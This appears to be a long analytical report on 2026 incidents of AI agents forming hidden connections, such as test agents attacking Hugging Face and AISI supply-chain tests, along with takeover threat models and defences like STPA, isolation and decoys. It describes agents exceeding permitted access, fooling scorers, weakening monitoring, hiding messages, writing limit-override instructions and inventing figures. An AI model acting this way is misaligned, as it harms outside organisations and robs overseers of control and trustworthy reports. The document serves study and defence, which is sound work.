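They could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI gave them further datasets on request. They also could not question the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's own investigation had worked and whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else.

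GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the team's reading, was also one of the two models in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check closely. They found no lies but could not rule them out. Using a model that had no part in the attack would have removed one source of doubt, though it might have made just as many honest mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but this pressure may have influenced what the report emphasises.

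Majid and colleagues at the company Asymmetric Security used only public data for their 48-hour investigation, so they needed no one's permission, and OpenAI could not limit their questions or remove their findings. However, they had no access to chains of thought and could see only what public services had kept. They found archived requests to a US Department of Education database and to Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, that looked like attempts to obtain non-public information, but they could not confirm that any had worked.

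Server logs from the two sites might have shown whether the attempts succeeded, since a site's owner can often see how the server responded. The lack of public evidence doesn't show that they failed. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning but worked mainly from OpenAI's records, so they didn't have a full view of the damage at Hugging Face either.

### The outages of November 2026

The Hugging Face case, in which an AI system turned out to be the unseen cause of a major incident, made people more willing to suspect an AI system when a series of technical failures hit the United States in November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours, and more than 18,000 flights were cancelled. By 17 November, there had also been failures at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security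 Agency (NSA) and other organisations.

On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert suspected "SI", or superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, of causing the incidents. The expert's theory was that AI programs that write and correct their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). He called the incidents individually unrelated and said he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks.

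Investigations and company statements pointed to ordinary causes. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) lists a router installation for the FAA, a software bug for JPMorgan Chase and a network capacity problem for Microsoft. It also says that officials and the companies had reported no evidence of malicious AI activity.

Not all of these explanations were complete. The new router, at a radio communications site in Arkansas, set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overloaded a government communications system. Four days after the flights stopped, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). But an unknown cause isn't evidence for any particular cause, and faulty settings are a much more common cause of network overloads than a hidden AI system.

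The early denials also went further than the evidence. Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how a company that doesn't know the cause of a failure can know that it wasn't a cyberattack. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) quotes a security specialist who says such statements may prove correct, but companies usually make them before the investigation is finished. A statement that they had found no evidence of an attack so far would have been easier to defend.

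T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were statistically improbable and pointed to something shared, such as a supplier, an update or AI. Whether he is right depends on how often major outages normally occur, and he gave no figure. If they happened independently at an average of two a week, six or more would occur in about 1.7% of weeks, or nearly once a year. If the average were one a week, this would happen about once in 32 years. News coverage can also make a cluster look larger, because journalists are more likely to report a minor failure in the days after a major one.

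Even if the outages shared a cause, it may not have been an AI agent. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI tools were finding security flaws so quickly that companies had to repair many systems at once, which put older systems under strain. If he is right, AI contributed to the outages without touching any of the systems that failed. Investigators could test this by checking whether each failure followed an urgent security repair.

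### Evidence for a hidden AI cause

The July match and the November speculation suggest what investigators should have before they assert that a hidden AI system caused an event:

1. A particular AI system, with evidence that it was running at the time.
2. A path from that system to the one that failed, with records of its use. This would be especially demanding for the NSA's internal network, which does not connect to the public internet.
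3. A distinctive item in both sides' records, preferably one that was never public, which unrelated incidents would be unlikely to share.
4. Good reason to think that the failure would not have happened without the AI system. This is the comparison behind Goguen and Meseguer's test. For the FAA, engineers could install the same router on a test network with no AI present. If the overload recurred, they would have no need of an AI explanation.

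The Hugging Face investigators had most of this by 20 July, and the agents' records supplied the rest. The superintelligence theory met none of the four conditions, because nobody had named a system. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's admission largely took the place of a match. The admission is fairly strong evidence that the breach happened, since the company had little to gain by inventing it, but weaker evidence that the damage was limited.

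Investigators need much less evidence to start looking for a cause than to assert one. On 17 July OpenAI had no grounds for announcing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it knew that it had been running hacking tests and that Hugging Face suspected AI agents. Searching its agents' records for Hugging Face's name would probably have exposed the attack three days earlier.

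## Whether a hidden connection could lead to catastrophe

None of the cases so far was a catastrophe, if that means harm on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars or many thousands of deaths. The argument that a hidden connection could cause one has five premises:

1. Hidden connections keep occurring.
2. Some last long enough to matter.
3. Some reach resources sufficient for very large harm, such as money, computing power or the controls of an essential service.
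4. What passes through them, whether instructions, programs or an agent's work, aims at that harm or is indifferent to it.
5. People cannot stop it in time.

All five premises have to be true of one connection, or of several that work together. OpenAI's agents used the German-language wiki for more than five weeks, but got little from it besides answers and ways around their limits. The attack on Hugging Face reached live systems, but lasted only two and a half days. A long list of cases can therefore illustrate every premise without including one case that satisfies all five.

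### Accidents, attackers and AI systems with their own aims

Ordinary work could cause the harm without any person or agent intending it. Suppose thousands of agents at a payments company all depend on one server, and the people in charge don't know it. Each agent keeps retrying a failed request, the server crashes under the load, and shops across the country can't take payments.

People could also direct the harm, for example by using a command channel to make other people's machines attack a power grid. Or an AI system could direct it to pursue an aim nobody gave it, such as staying in operation. The premises must establish different things for each version of the argument.

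| Premise | By-product of a task | Directed by people | Directed by AI systems with their own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such connections recur | Needed, because an accident needs many chances | Not needed; an attacker can make or look for a suitable one | Not strictly needed; one lasting connection could be enough |
| Some last long enough | Minutes may be enough | Needed until the attack is complete | Probably needed for months, through changes of model |
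| They reach enough resources | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Aim or indifference | Indifference is enough | A person has the aim, and the model only has to comply | The system itself must have the aim |
| People cannot stop it in time | Needed, though nothing may be resisting them | Needed, against attackers who adapt | Needed, against a system that may hide or resist |

Evidence for one version may barely support another. If an agent damages a server while trying to pass a test, the damage is a harmful by-product, but it is poor evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own.

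### Was the Hugging Face attack an outlier?

Some experimental evidence supports OpenAI's claim that a rare combination of causes made the attack an outlier. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the standing instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. If that holds generally, customers' agents are much less likely than test agents to open such paths.

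The best evidence that hidden connections will recur is the number of organisations that have already had them. The 2026 cases also involved Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Trajectory Labs. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed its agents trying to mine cryptocurrency and to open connections that would let an outside server reach a machine behind a firewall. Some of these incidents were predictable. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since they had internet access and no filters on dangerous requests.

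Other combinations of causes have produced similar behaviour, though OpenAI may be right that its own combination was rare. Even a low rate can produce many cases if there are enough runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test run in 100,000 opens a harmful path, and that commercial safeguards reduce this to one in 10 million. A company with a billion commercial runs a year would still have about 100 such cases. Recurrence is therefore the easiest premise to support, but it is the least alarming by itself because most cases would probably be trivial.

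### How long a connection can last

In May, agents began leaving one another messages on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, but agents took control of it again on 19 July. Later agents could use material that earlier ones left behind, so access did not depend on any agent staying active.

Criminals maintain much larger networks. A botnet is a group of machines that somebody has infected and can command through a connection hidden from their owners. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) describes an operation in March by American, German and Canadian authorities against four botnets. Together, the four included more than three million infected devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers.

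John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that keeping control for long would be harder for an AI system because its model has to run somewhere. He says taking over the internet would require huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce, and that agents would need human help to get them. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, thinks the same shortage limits criminals.

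Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, describes a possible way around this in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. An agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's computers, where its developer could not switch it off. It could then hack more machines or find money to pay for them. The ROME agents tried to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests that agents may seek money, but moving a large model to new computers is a much bigger step. The model behind the Hugging Face attack in July never left OpenAI's computers.

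The shortage of chips is a strong objection to many independent copies of a powerful model, but a weaker one to an AI-run botnet. An infected camera needs only a small program that follows commands, and the model that issues them can run in one place. Defenders could stop new instructions by cutting off that model, though a program that spreads by itself would keep spreading.

### Amodei's botnet

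The best-known claim about how far such a network could reach comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down. In it, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

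Amodei's reasons, quoted at length in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, start from the Hugging Face attack. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He also warns against treating the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

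Amodei described what a swarm might become able to do, without predicting that one would do it. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so the absence of such a botnet in December 2026 is not evidence against his claim.

Many security experts disagreed with him, Sabin (2026) reported three days later in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, told CBS News that the internet has no central switch. It is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems, so no single method of attack would work on all of them. The internet connects billions of devices, so the three million in the March botnets were less than 0.3% of them.

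That diversity protects the internet less if an attacker can cheaply work out a new method for each target. On 1 December, AISI published evidence that this is becoming cheaper. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.

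The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

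At $168 each, break-ins at a million networks would cost $168 million and use about 73 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. An operation that large would be hard to hide on an AI company's servers. The December result makes Amodei's claim somewhat more plausible than it was in September, but attacking many well-defended networks at once would still take a great deal of computing power.

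An attack could be catastrophic without reaching the whole internet, as the computer scientist Moshe Vardi pointed out to CBS News. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. The affected organisations had separate networks but relied on the same supplier, so the diversity Misra described did not protect them. Anyone who secretly controlled such a supplier's updates could reach all its customers.

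In late November 2026, an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants unable to use many of its online services. The disruption had reached its fifth day by 1 December, and the government had not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, which describes the attack as AI-assisted. The attack is evidence that AI-assisted attacks can interrupt an essential service, but not that an AI system was acting without human direction. The American outages earlier that month are even weaker evidence, because the explanations found so far are technical faults.

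Stuart Russell expects similar failures outside computer security. At a summit in November, he said that loss-of-control events had so far happened in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets", Hindustan Times reports. He pointed out that OpenAI had asked its agents to do well in a test, and they had stolen information from another company to do so. Agents told to make money might steal information to trade on. This would harm other investors but might not endanger the whole market. A crash would probably need something more, such as trading programs that react to one another as the booksellers' pricing programs did, but within seconds.

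### What the agents were willing to do

Both investigations agree that the Hugging Face agents were trying to get good test results, whether by finding solutions or by fooling the scorer. Neither found that the agents aimed to damage Hugging Face. Misra says in Hürriyet Daily News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", in sandboxes that no security engineer would have accepted. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the attack a case of negligence.

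Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented it. She thinks talk of machines with intentions benefits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and the company look less at fault. Olson (2026) also warns in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that words such as "wanting" carry assumptions about sentience and distract from inadequate safeguards.

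These are good reasons not to infer that the agents had lasting aims of their own, but they are weaker objections to the by-product version, which requires only indifference. An agent trained to get results without regard for whose systems it uses can do damage however we describe its motives. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

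It is less clear why such an agent would cause very large harm, since most tasks give it no reason to. An agent that needs a password gains nothing by shutting down a hospital, and it usually needs the surrounding systems to keep working. A catastrophe of this kind would probably have to be an accident, like the failure of OpenAI's package server on 4 July, which the agents caused by using it so heavily.

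### AISI's test of supply-chain attacks

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test measuring how often OpenAI's models attacked targets outside the defined scope of a security exercise. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier attempts in which ordinary methods had failed.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes responded by attacking third-party software that was not part of the exercise. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and first used them to submit harmless contributions. It then used other fake accounts to post comments supporting the malicious code until a reviewer in the simulation accepted it.

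GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The tests ran in a simulation without internet access, so the attacks affected no real systems.

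AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. Asking is an improvement only if the agent stops when it gets no clear answer.

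The result is hard to interpret mainly because Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. It might have behaved worse because it believed nobody could be hurt, or better because it suspected a test. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 had done so on the live internet in AISI's July tests, which makes this more credible for AI models in general, but not for Astra specifically.

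The rate of completed attacks depends on skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model may try and fail. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, Astra was generally less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Both findings could be true if Astra breaks rules less often in general but goes further when other methods have failed. A few serious violations matter more to the risk of catastrophe than many small ones.

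The 29.2% is good evidence that indifference to an operator's limits did not disappear as models became more capable, but it is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would attack someone.

### Cotra's warning about a hidden deployment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it may have been an early sign of AI systems pursuing aims of their own. Shortly after the investigators' report, she gave her personal view, comparing the attack with typical cheating from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. Relative to those cases, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She cited the number of agents, their cooperation even to their own detriment, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to deceive the scorer.

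She expected that within about six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, running there without the company's knowledge. She did not predict a takeover within that time. She finds it plausible that the agents would weaken the systems that could expose them and bring newer, more capable models into the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, including the development of the next models, until the group controlled the company. If governments and armed forces depend on these systems by then, the agents could seize power over those institutions too.

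The 50% is an impression, because nobody can measure how far cheating in a test is from taking over a company. The sequence also requires agents to have aims that last beyond the end of a run and the arrival of a new model, whereas the July agents' known aims concerned their test. Cotra acknowledges that these agents made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer, and she is unsure whether there will be another warning as clear.

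Her six months end in late February 2027, and the evidence since August partly supports her. In October, agents at OpenAI weakened the company's monitoring, though they took routine coding instructions as permission. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but isn't certain. OpenAI has also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their chains of thought, mostly in tests where it had told them to try. These findings suggest that agents are getting better at staying hidden, but don't yet show a lasting aim that would give them a reason to do so.

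### Whether people could stop it

Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it ended the agents' access. In the early hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 stores on the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. AISI says it contained its own July incident within about an hour of discovering it. These responses are the best reasons to think people can still stop such connections.

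By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version still running with little traffic and stopped it on 29 July. That version may well have been harmless, but the company evidently lacked a complete list of where its models were running, which it would need to be sure of ending a hidden deployment.

Most of the delay in the documented cases came before anyone understood what was happening. OpenAI took nine days to discover its own role in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had been able to do irreversible harm within a day, shutting them down immediately on discovery would have been too late. People stopped the July attack before it became a catastrophe, but that outcome depended on what the agents were trying to do as well as on how well people responded.

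If people direct the attack, they may also run the model themselves. Closing an account won't stop an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machines, and the AI company can't switch it off, so the targets have to defend themselves. OpenAI called July's attack an outlier, but it advises companies to treat deliberate attacks by groups of cooperating agents as a credible near-term threat, and expects them to be more sophisticated. Both can be true because an attacker can deliberately recreate what happened by chance at OpenAI.

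Motive is probably the main limit on attacks directed by people. The operators of the March botnets sold access to infected devices, and the people behind the Skynet instructions wanted cryptocurrency. Criminals who make their living from the internet have little reason to destroy it. A state at war might have a reason to, but it would have to consider retaliation and damage to its own networks.

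Russell's deeper concern is about systems that don't exist yet. He asked in November how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". OpenAI's success in July involved agents that often stated their plans and ran on the company's own computers. That success is much weaker evidence about more capable systems that hide their plans or run elsewhere.

### AI as a normal technology

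Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent of it. They reject the common picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They intend the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

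In February 2026 both coauthored a paper that proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because progress on reliability had lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Both works came out before the summer's incidents, so neither covers them, but the same approach can be applied.

This approach fits much of what happened. The agents relied on software flaws, leaked passwords and a shared credential, which are familiar problems with known remedies. AISI's supply-chain result also looks like a reliability failure, since the same model stayed within its limits in some runs but not in others. The approach fits less well with the 1,200 agents that organised themselves into teams for a purpose nobody had given them. Electricity doesn't behave this way, but that difference alone doesn't make the agents a separate species.

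Even if AI is a normal technology, it could cause a catastrophe. Ordinary software caused the 2024 outages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to the Hugging Face attack. If the attack was a normal accident in his sense, similar accidents will happen again unless operators simplify the systems or slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that AI systems with their own aims could cause a catastrophe than to the claim that accidents or human attackers could.

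### Why multiplying the premises misleads

Someone might try to estimate the risk by giving each premise a probability and multiplying. With an invented figure of 50% for each of the five, the result is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But that is correct only if the premises are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't make another more likely. The general rule is

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4).

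The later factors may be far above 50% if the premises share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that competition leads AI companies to deploy much more capable agents with poor oversight. The agents' abilities would help them find more paths, keep them open and reach further. Poor oversight would leave indifferent behaviour uncorrected and delay its discovery. Say that each premise then has an 80% chance of being true, against 20% if the companies are more careful. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is

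0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16%.

In the next table, we vary the strength of the shared cause, again with invented numbers. We assume that the premises are independent once we know whether the cause is present.

| Chance of each premise if the cause is present | Chance if it is absent | Overall chance of each premise | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
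| 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

At OpenAI, some conditions helped make several premises true. The research model's persistence helped its agents find the message board and kept them attacking when they could have stopped. The tests ran without commercial safeguards, which left the agents freer to act and removed some ways of noticing them.

One premise can also make another less likely. An attack with wide reach affects more people, so someone is more likely to notice it. Suppose people fail to stop 10% of far-reaching connections and 90% of minor ones. If half of all connections are far-reaching, the fifth premise still has a 50% chance of being true overall. But if everything else is independent, the chance that all five premises are true falls to 0.5⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.6%.

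Five identical guesses can thus give a combined probability anywhere from under 1% to 50%, and none of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. Estimating that risk requires taking the premises in order and judging how likely each would be if the earlier ones were true. Dangerous connections may well be easy to stop in most cases, but the risk depends on the probability of stopping one that has already gone unnoticed for months and reached the controls of a power grid.

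## How hidden connections can be found or prevented

A hidden connection does no harm until something uses it, so the best time to look for one is while the operator is still designing the system.

### Tracing paths before launch

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's accident model. Older methods look for parts that might break, which suits machines whose parts behave predictably. Barrett and colleagues prefer STPA for AI because AI systems learn and adapt, and can cause harm even when no part has broken. The method has four steps, shown here for a package server that many test agents use.

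**1. Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome in the world that the operator wants to prevent, such as damage to another company's computers or a test result that doesn't measure what one agent can do alone. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Here, both losses could result from the same hazard, a run receiving information from another run. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that no run may receive information from another.

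**2. Draw who controls what, and by which feedback.** Staff launch and stop runs, administrators set the server's permissions, and both receive logs. Each run sends requests to the server and gets packages in return. If the drawing has separate boxes for two runs, A and B, the analyst can follow one arrow from A to the server and another from the server to B. An analyst might instead draw a single box marked "run" because the runs are all alike, but that would hide the path between runs, since whatever leaves the box comes back to the same box.

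The labels on the arrows matter as much as the boxes. If A's arrow is labelled "asks for a package", the diagram shows no path from A to B. The path appears only if the label includes everything the interface allows, which here means "asks for a package, and leaves an entry that other runs can list".

**3. List unsafe control actions.** The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, gives four ways a command can be unsafe. Here is how they might apply to the command to halt a test.

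| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff learn that runs are exchanging messages but let the test continue |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The halt deletes the only record of which outside systems the agents reached |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Staff halt the test after agents have shared working passwords |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff restart the test before clearing out what agents left on the server |

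OpenAI's staff took the first of these courses on 27 June.

**4. Analysts write scenarios that explain each unsafe action.** They check each part of the control loop for faults that could lead to the action. Staff might let the test continue because they wrongly believe that runs can't help one another, which is a fault in the controller's understanding of the system. The log might show only one shared account, which is a fault in the feedback. Staff might also order a halt that misses one version of the model, as happened at OpenAI in late July. Each scenario suggests a repair, such as separate accounts or a complete list of running models.

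STPA finds only the paths that analysts think to ask about. After OpenAI closed the first message board, its agents built a second out of folder names. To find that path with STPA, an analyst would have had to ask beforehand whether a folder name could carry a message. Barrett and colleagues offer AI-related prompts to help analysts think of such questions, but their 2025 paper doesn't cover systems of several agents, so it offers little help with a path from A to B. It also doesn't address alignment, so it can't indicate how likely an agent is to use a path.

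An operator can find some paths that nobody thought of by planting a unique string of characters in run A's files and searching the records of every other run for it. If the string turns up, it leaked through some path, even if nobody knows yet which one. But this test finds only paths that agents use during the trial, and only if they copy the string unchanged. If none of *n* independent trials shows a leak, the operator can be 95% confident only that leaks occur in fewer than about 3/*n* of runs. With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 leaks in a million runs.

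OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems and look for weak points. Such attacks could themselves do damage, so *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises using AI for them only where an agent that strays can't harm critical systems. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

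### Removing the paths

Operators can close unneeded paths once they know about them. The American guidance recommends giving agents only the access their task requires, discarding infrastructure after one use, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels.

The simplest change is to give each run its own credential, which expires when the run ends. The server's log then shows which run did what, and staff can shut out one run without stopping the rest. But separate credentials don't isolate the runs. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new runs by 6 July, and agents were exchanging messages again two days later.

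Removing shared writable storage goes further. The operator can choose the packages in advance and give every run a fixed, read-only copy. This is like the folder in which each agent sees only its own files. A server that fetches packages on request and keeps them is less safe, even if agents can't write to it directly, because a run may infer from a package's unusually fast arrival that another run has already requested it. This path carries very little information, but the fixed copy removes it too.

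An operator can limit what agents can reach by blocking all outbound connections except those on an approved list. The list has to account for indirect routes. OpenAI's test runs had no direct internet access, but they could reach a server that did. OpenAI now bars high-risk runs from direct and indirect internet access, except for a service that supplies cached web pages. Other research runs need case-by-case approval to fetch live pages. The company is also adding controls to prevent a run, or a service that agents have taken over, from changing its own network limits.

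No single barrier reliably contains agents that can find new software flaws, so OpenAI recommends several independent ones. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing its sandbox tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but the agent then got round them through the package server. OpenAI had two layers, but they weren't independent because both allowed traffic to the same server. If each layer fails once in a hundred attempts, two independent layers fail together once in 10,000, but two that depend on the same server may fail together once in a hundred.

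OpenAI is now placing risky code in virtual machines with two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule might have stopped the test on 27 June. In August, OpenAI described many of these changes as still under way, and agents weakened its monitoring again in October.

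### Making agents less likely to use a path

An operator can also try to change what agents do with the paths that remain. In OpenAI's research tests, models normally get short, general instructions. Its commercial coding product, Codex, adds instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, along with the software that connects the model to its tools. With these additions, the rate at which models compromised systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's experiments on ExploitGym.

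The fall is promising for such a simple measure, but OpenAI reported the result itself and calls the experiments preliminary. Its phrase "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. One passage of its report attributes the fall to the ChatGPT set-up and another to Codex, and neither gives the starting rate or the number of runs.

Even if the figure is right, it is hard to predict how a group of agents would be affected. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board in July. If the commercial set-up had reduced joining by the same factor, about a dozen would have joined. A dozen might have been too few to organise anything, or they might have attracted others. Instructions also don't always work. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets after the UK's AI Security Institute had told it which systems were in scope. And better instructions leave the path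 open for an intruder or a faulty file.

Filters that refuse hacking requests would defeat the purpose of a test that measures the most a model can do. Telling an agent which systems are off limits probably would not, because it can obey and still use all its skill on the permitted target.

### Helping outsiders notice

Organisations whose websites agents visit can't inspect an operator's design or read its logs, but they could report a problem sooner if they knew whose agent they were dealing with. The operator's network gateway could add a cryptographic signature and a run number to each request. The signature would let the website verify which operator was responsible, and the run number would let the operator find the run. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for signing web requests.

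The gateway has to add the signature outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot remove it. The signature is still lost if the agent goes through someone else's service. When OpenAI's agents used the scanning service urlquery.net, the sites they probed received requests from the scanner. Criminals have no reason to sign their agents' requests, and honest operators may hesitate to do so if websites respond by blocking their agents. Signatures would therefore help most when a cooperative operator has made a mistake, as in many of the 2026 cases.

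Decoys work without anyone's cooperation. A decoy might be a fake password or server that no legitimate task requires, so almost any use of it is suspicious. Symantec's decoy model revealed the Skynet instructions this way. The American agencies suggest that operators also put decoys inside their own systems to detect agents that have exceeded their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires.

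Decoys are useful mainly because they produce few false alarms. Take the earlier example of a million runs, of which 100 take part in a hidden connection. Suppose 20 of those try a fake password, and one run outside the 100 does so by accident. The operator gets 21 alerts, and about 95% of them are true, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary monitor. But the decoy misses the other 80 runs in the hidden connection. Agents may also recognise a decoy, as some recognised the copy of Epoch AI's website. In July, agents could have exchanged messages without trying a fake password.

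People who notice a problem need to know whom to tell, as the delay over OpenAI's Medicare email showed. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies that train or test agents to set up ways for affected outsiders to contact them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance is written for AI companies and their customers, not for the organisations that agents harm. The objection is fair, though the guidance asks operators to coordinate with those organisations.

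The article also advises potential victims to keep their logs longer. It gives the example of a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which went undetected for 72 days. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have had no record of such an incident to compare with the operator's records.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's leaders had known of the German-language wiki case for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six cases from its own records. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents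 going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describe these cases.

| What the models did | What it connected |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote instructions to disregard its normal limits into 27 summaries of its own work | Earlier and later parts of a task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training, left itself notes about concealing mistakes | Earlier and later parts of a task |
| A model used a leaked access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | The model and an outside service |
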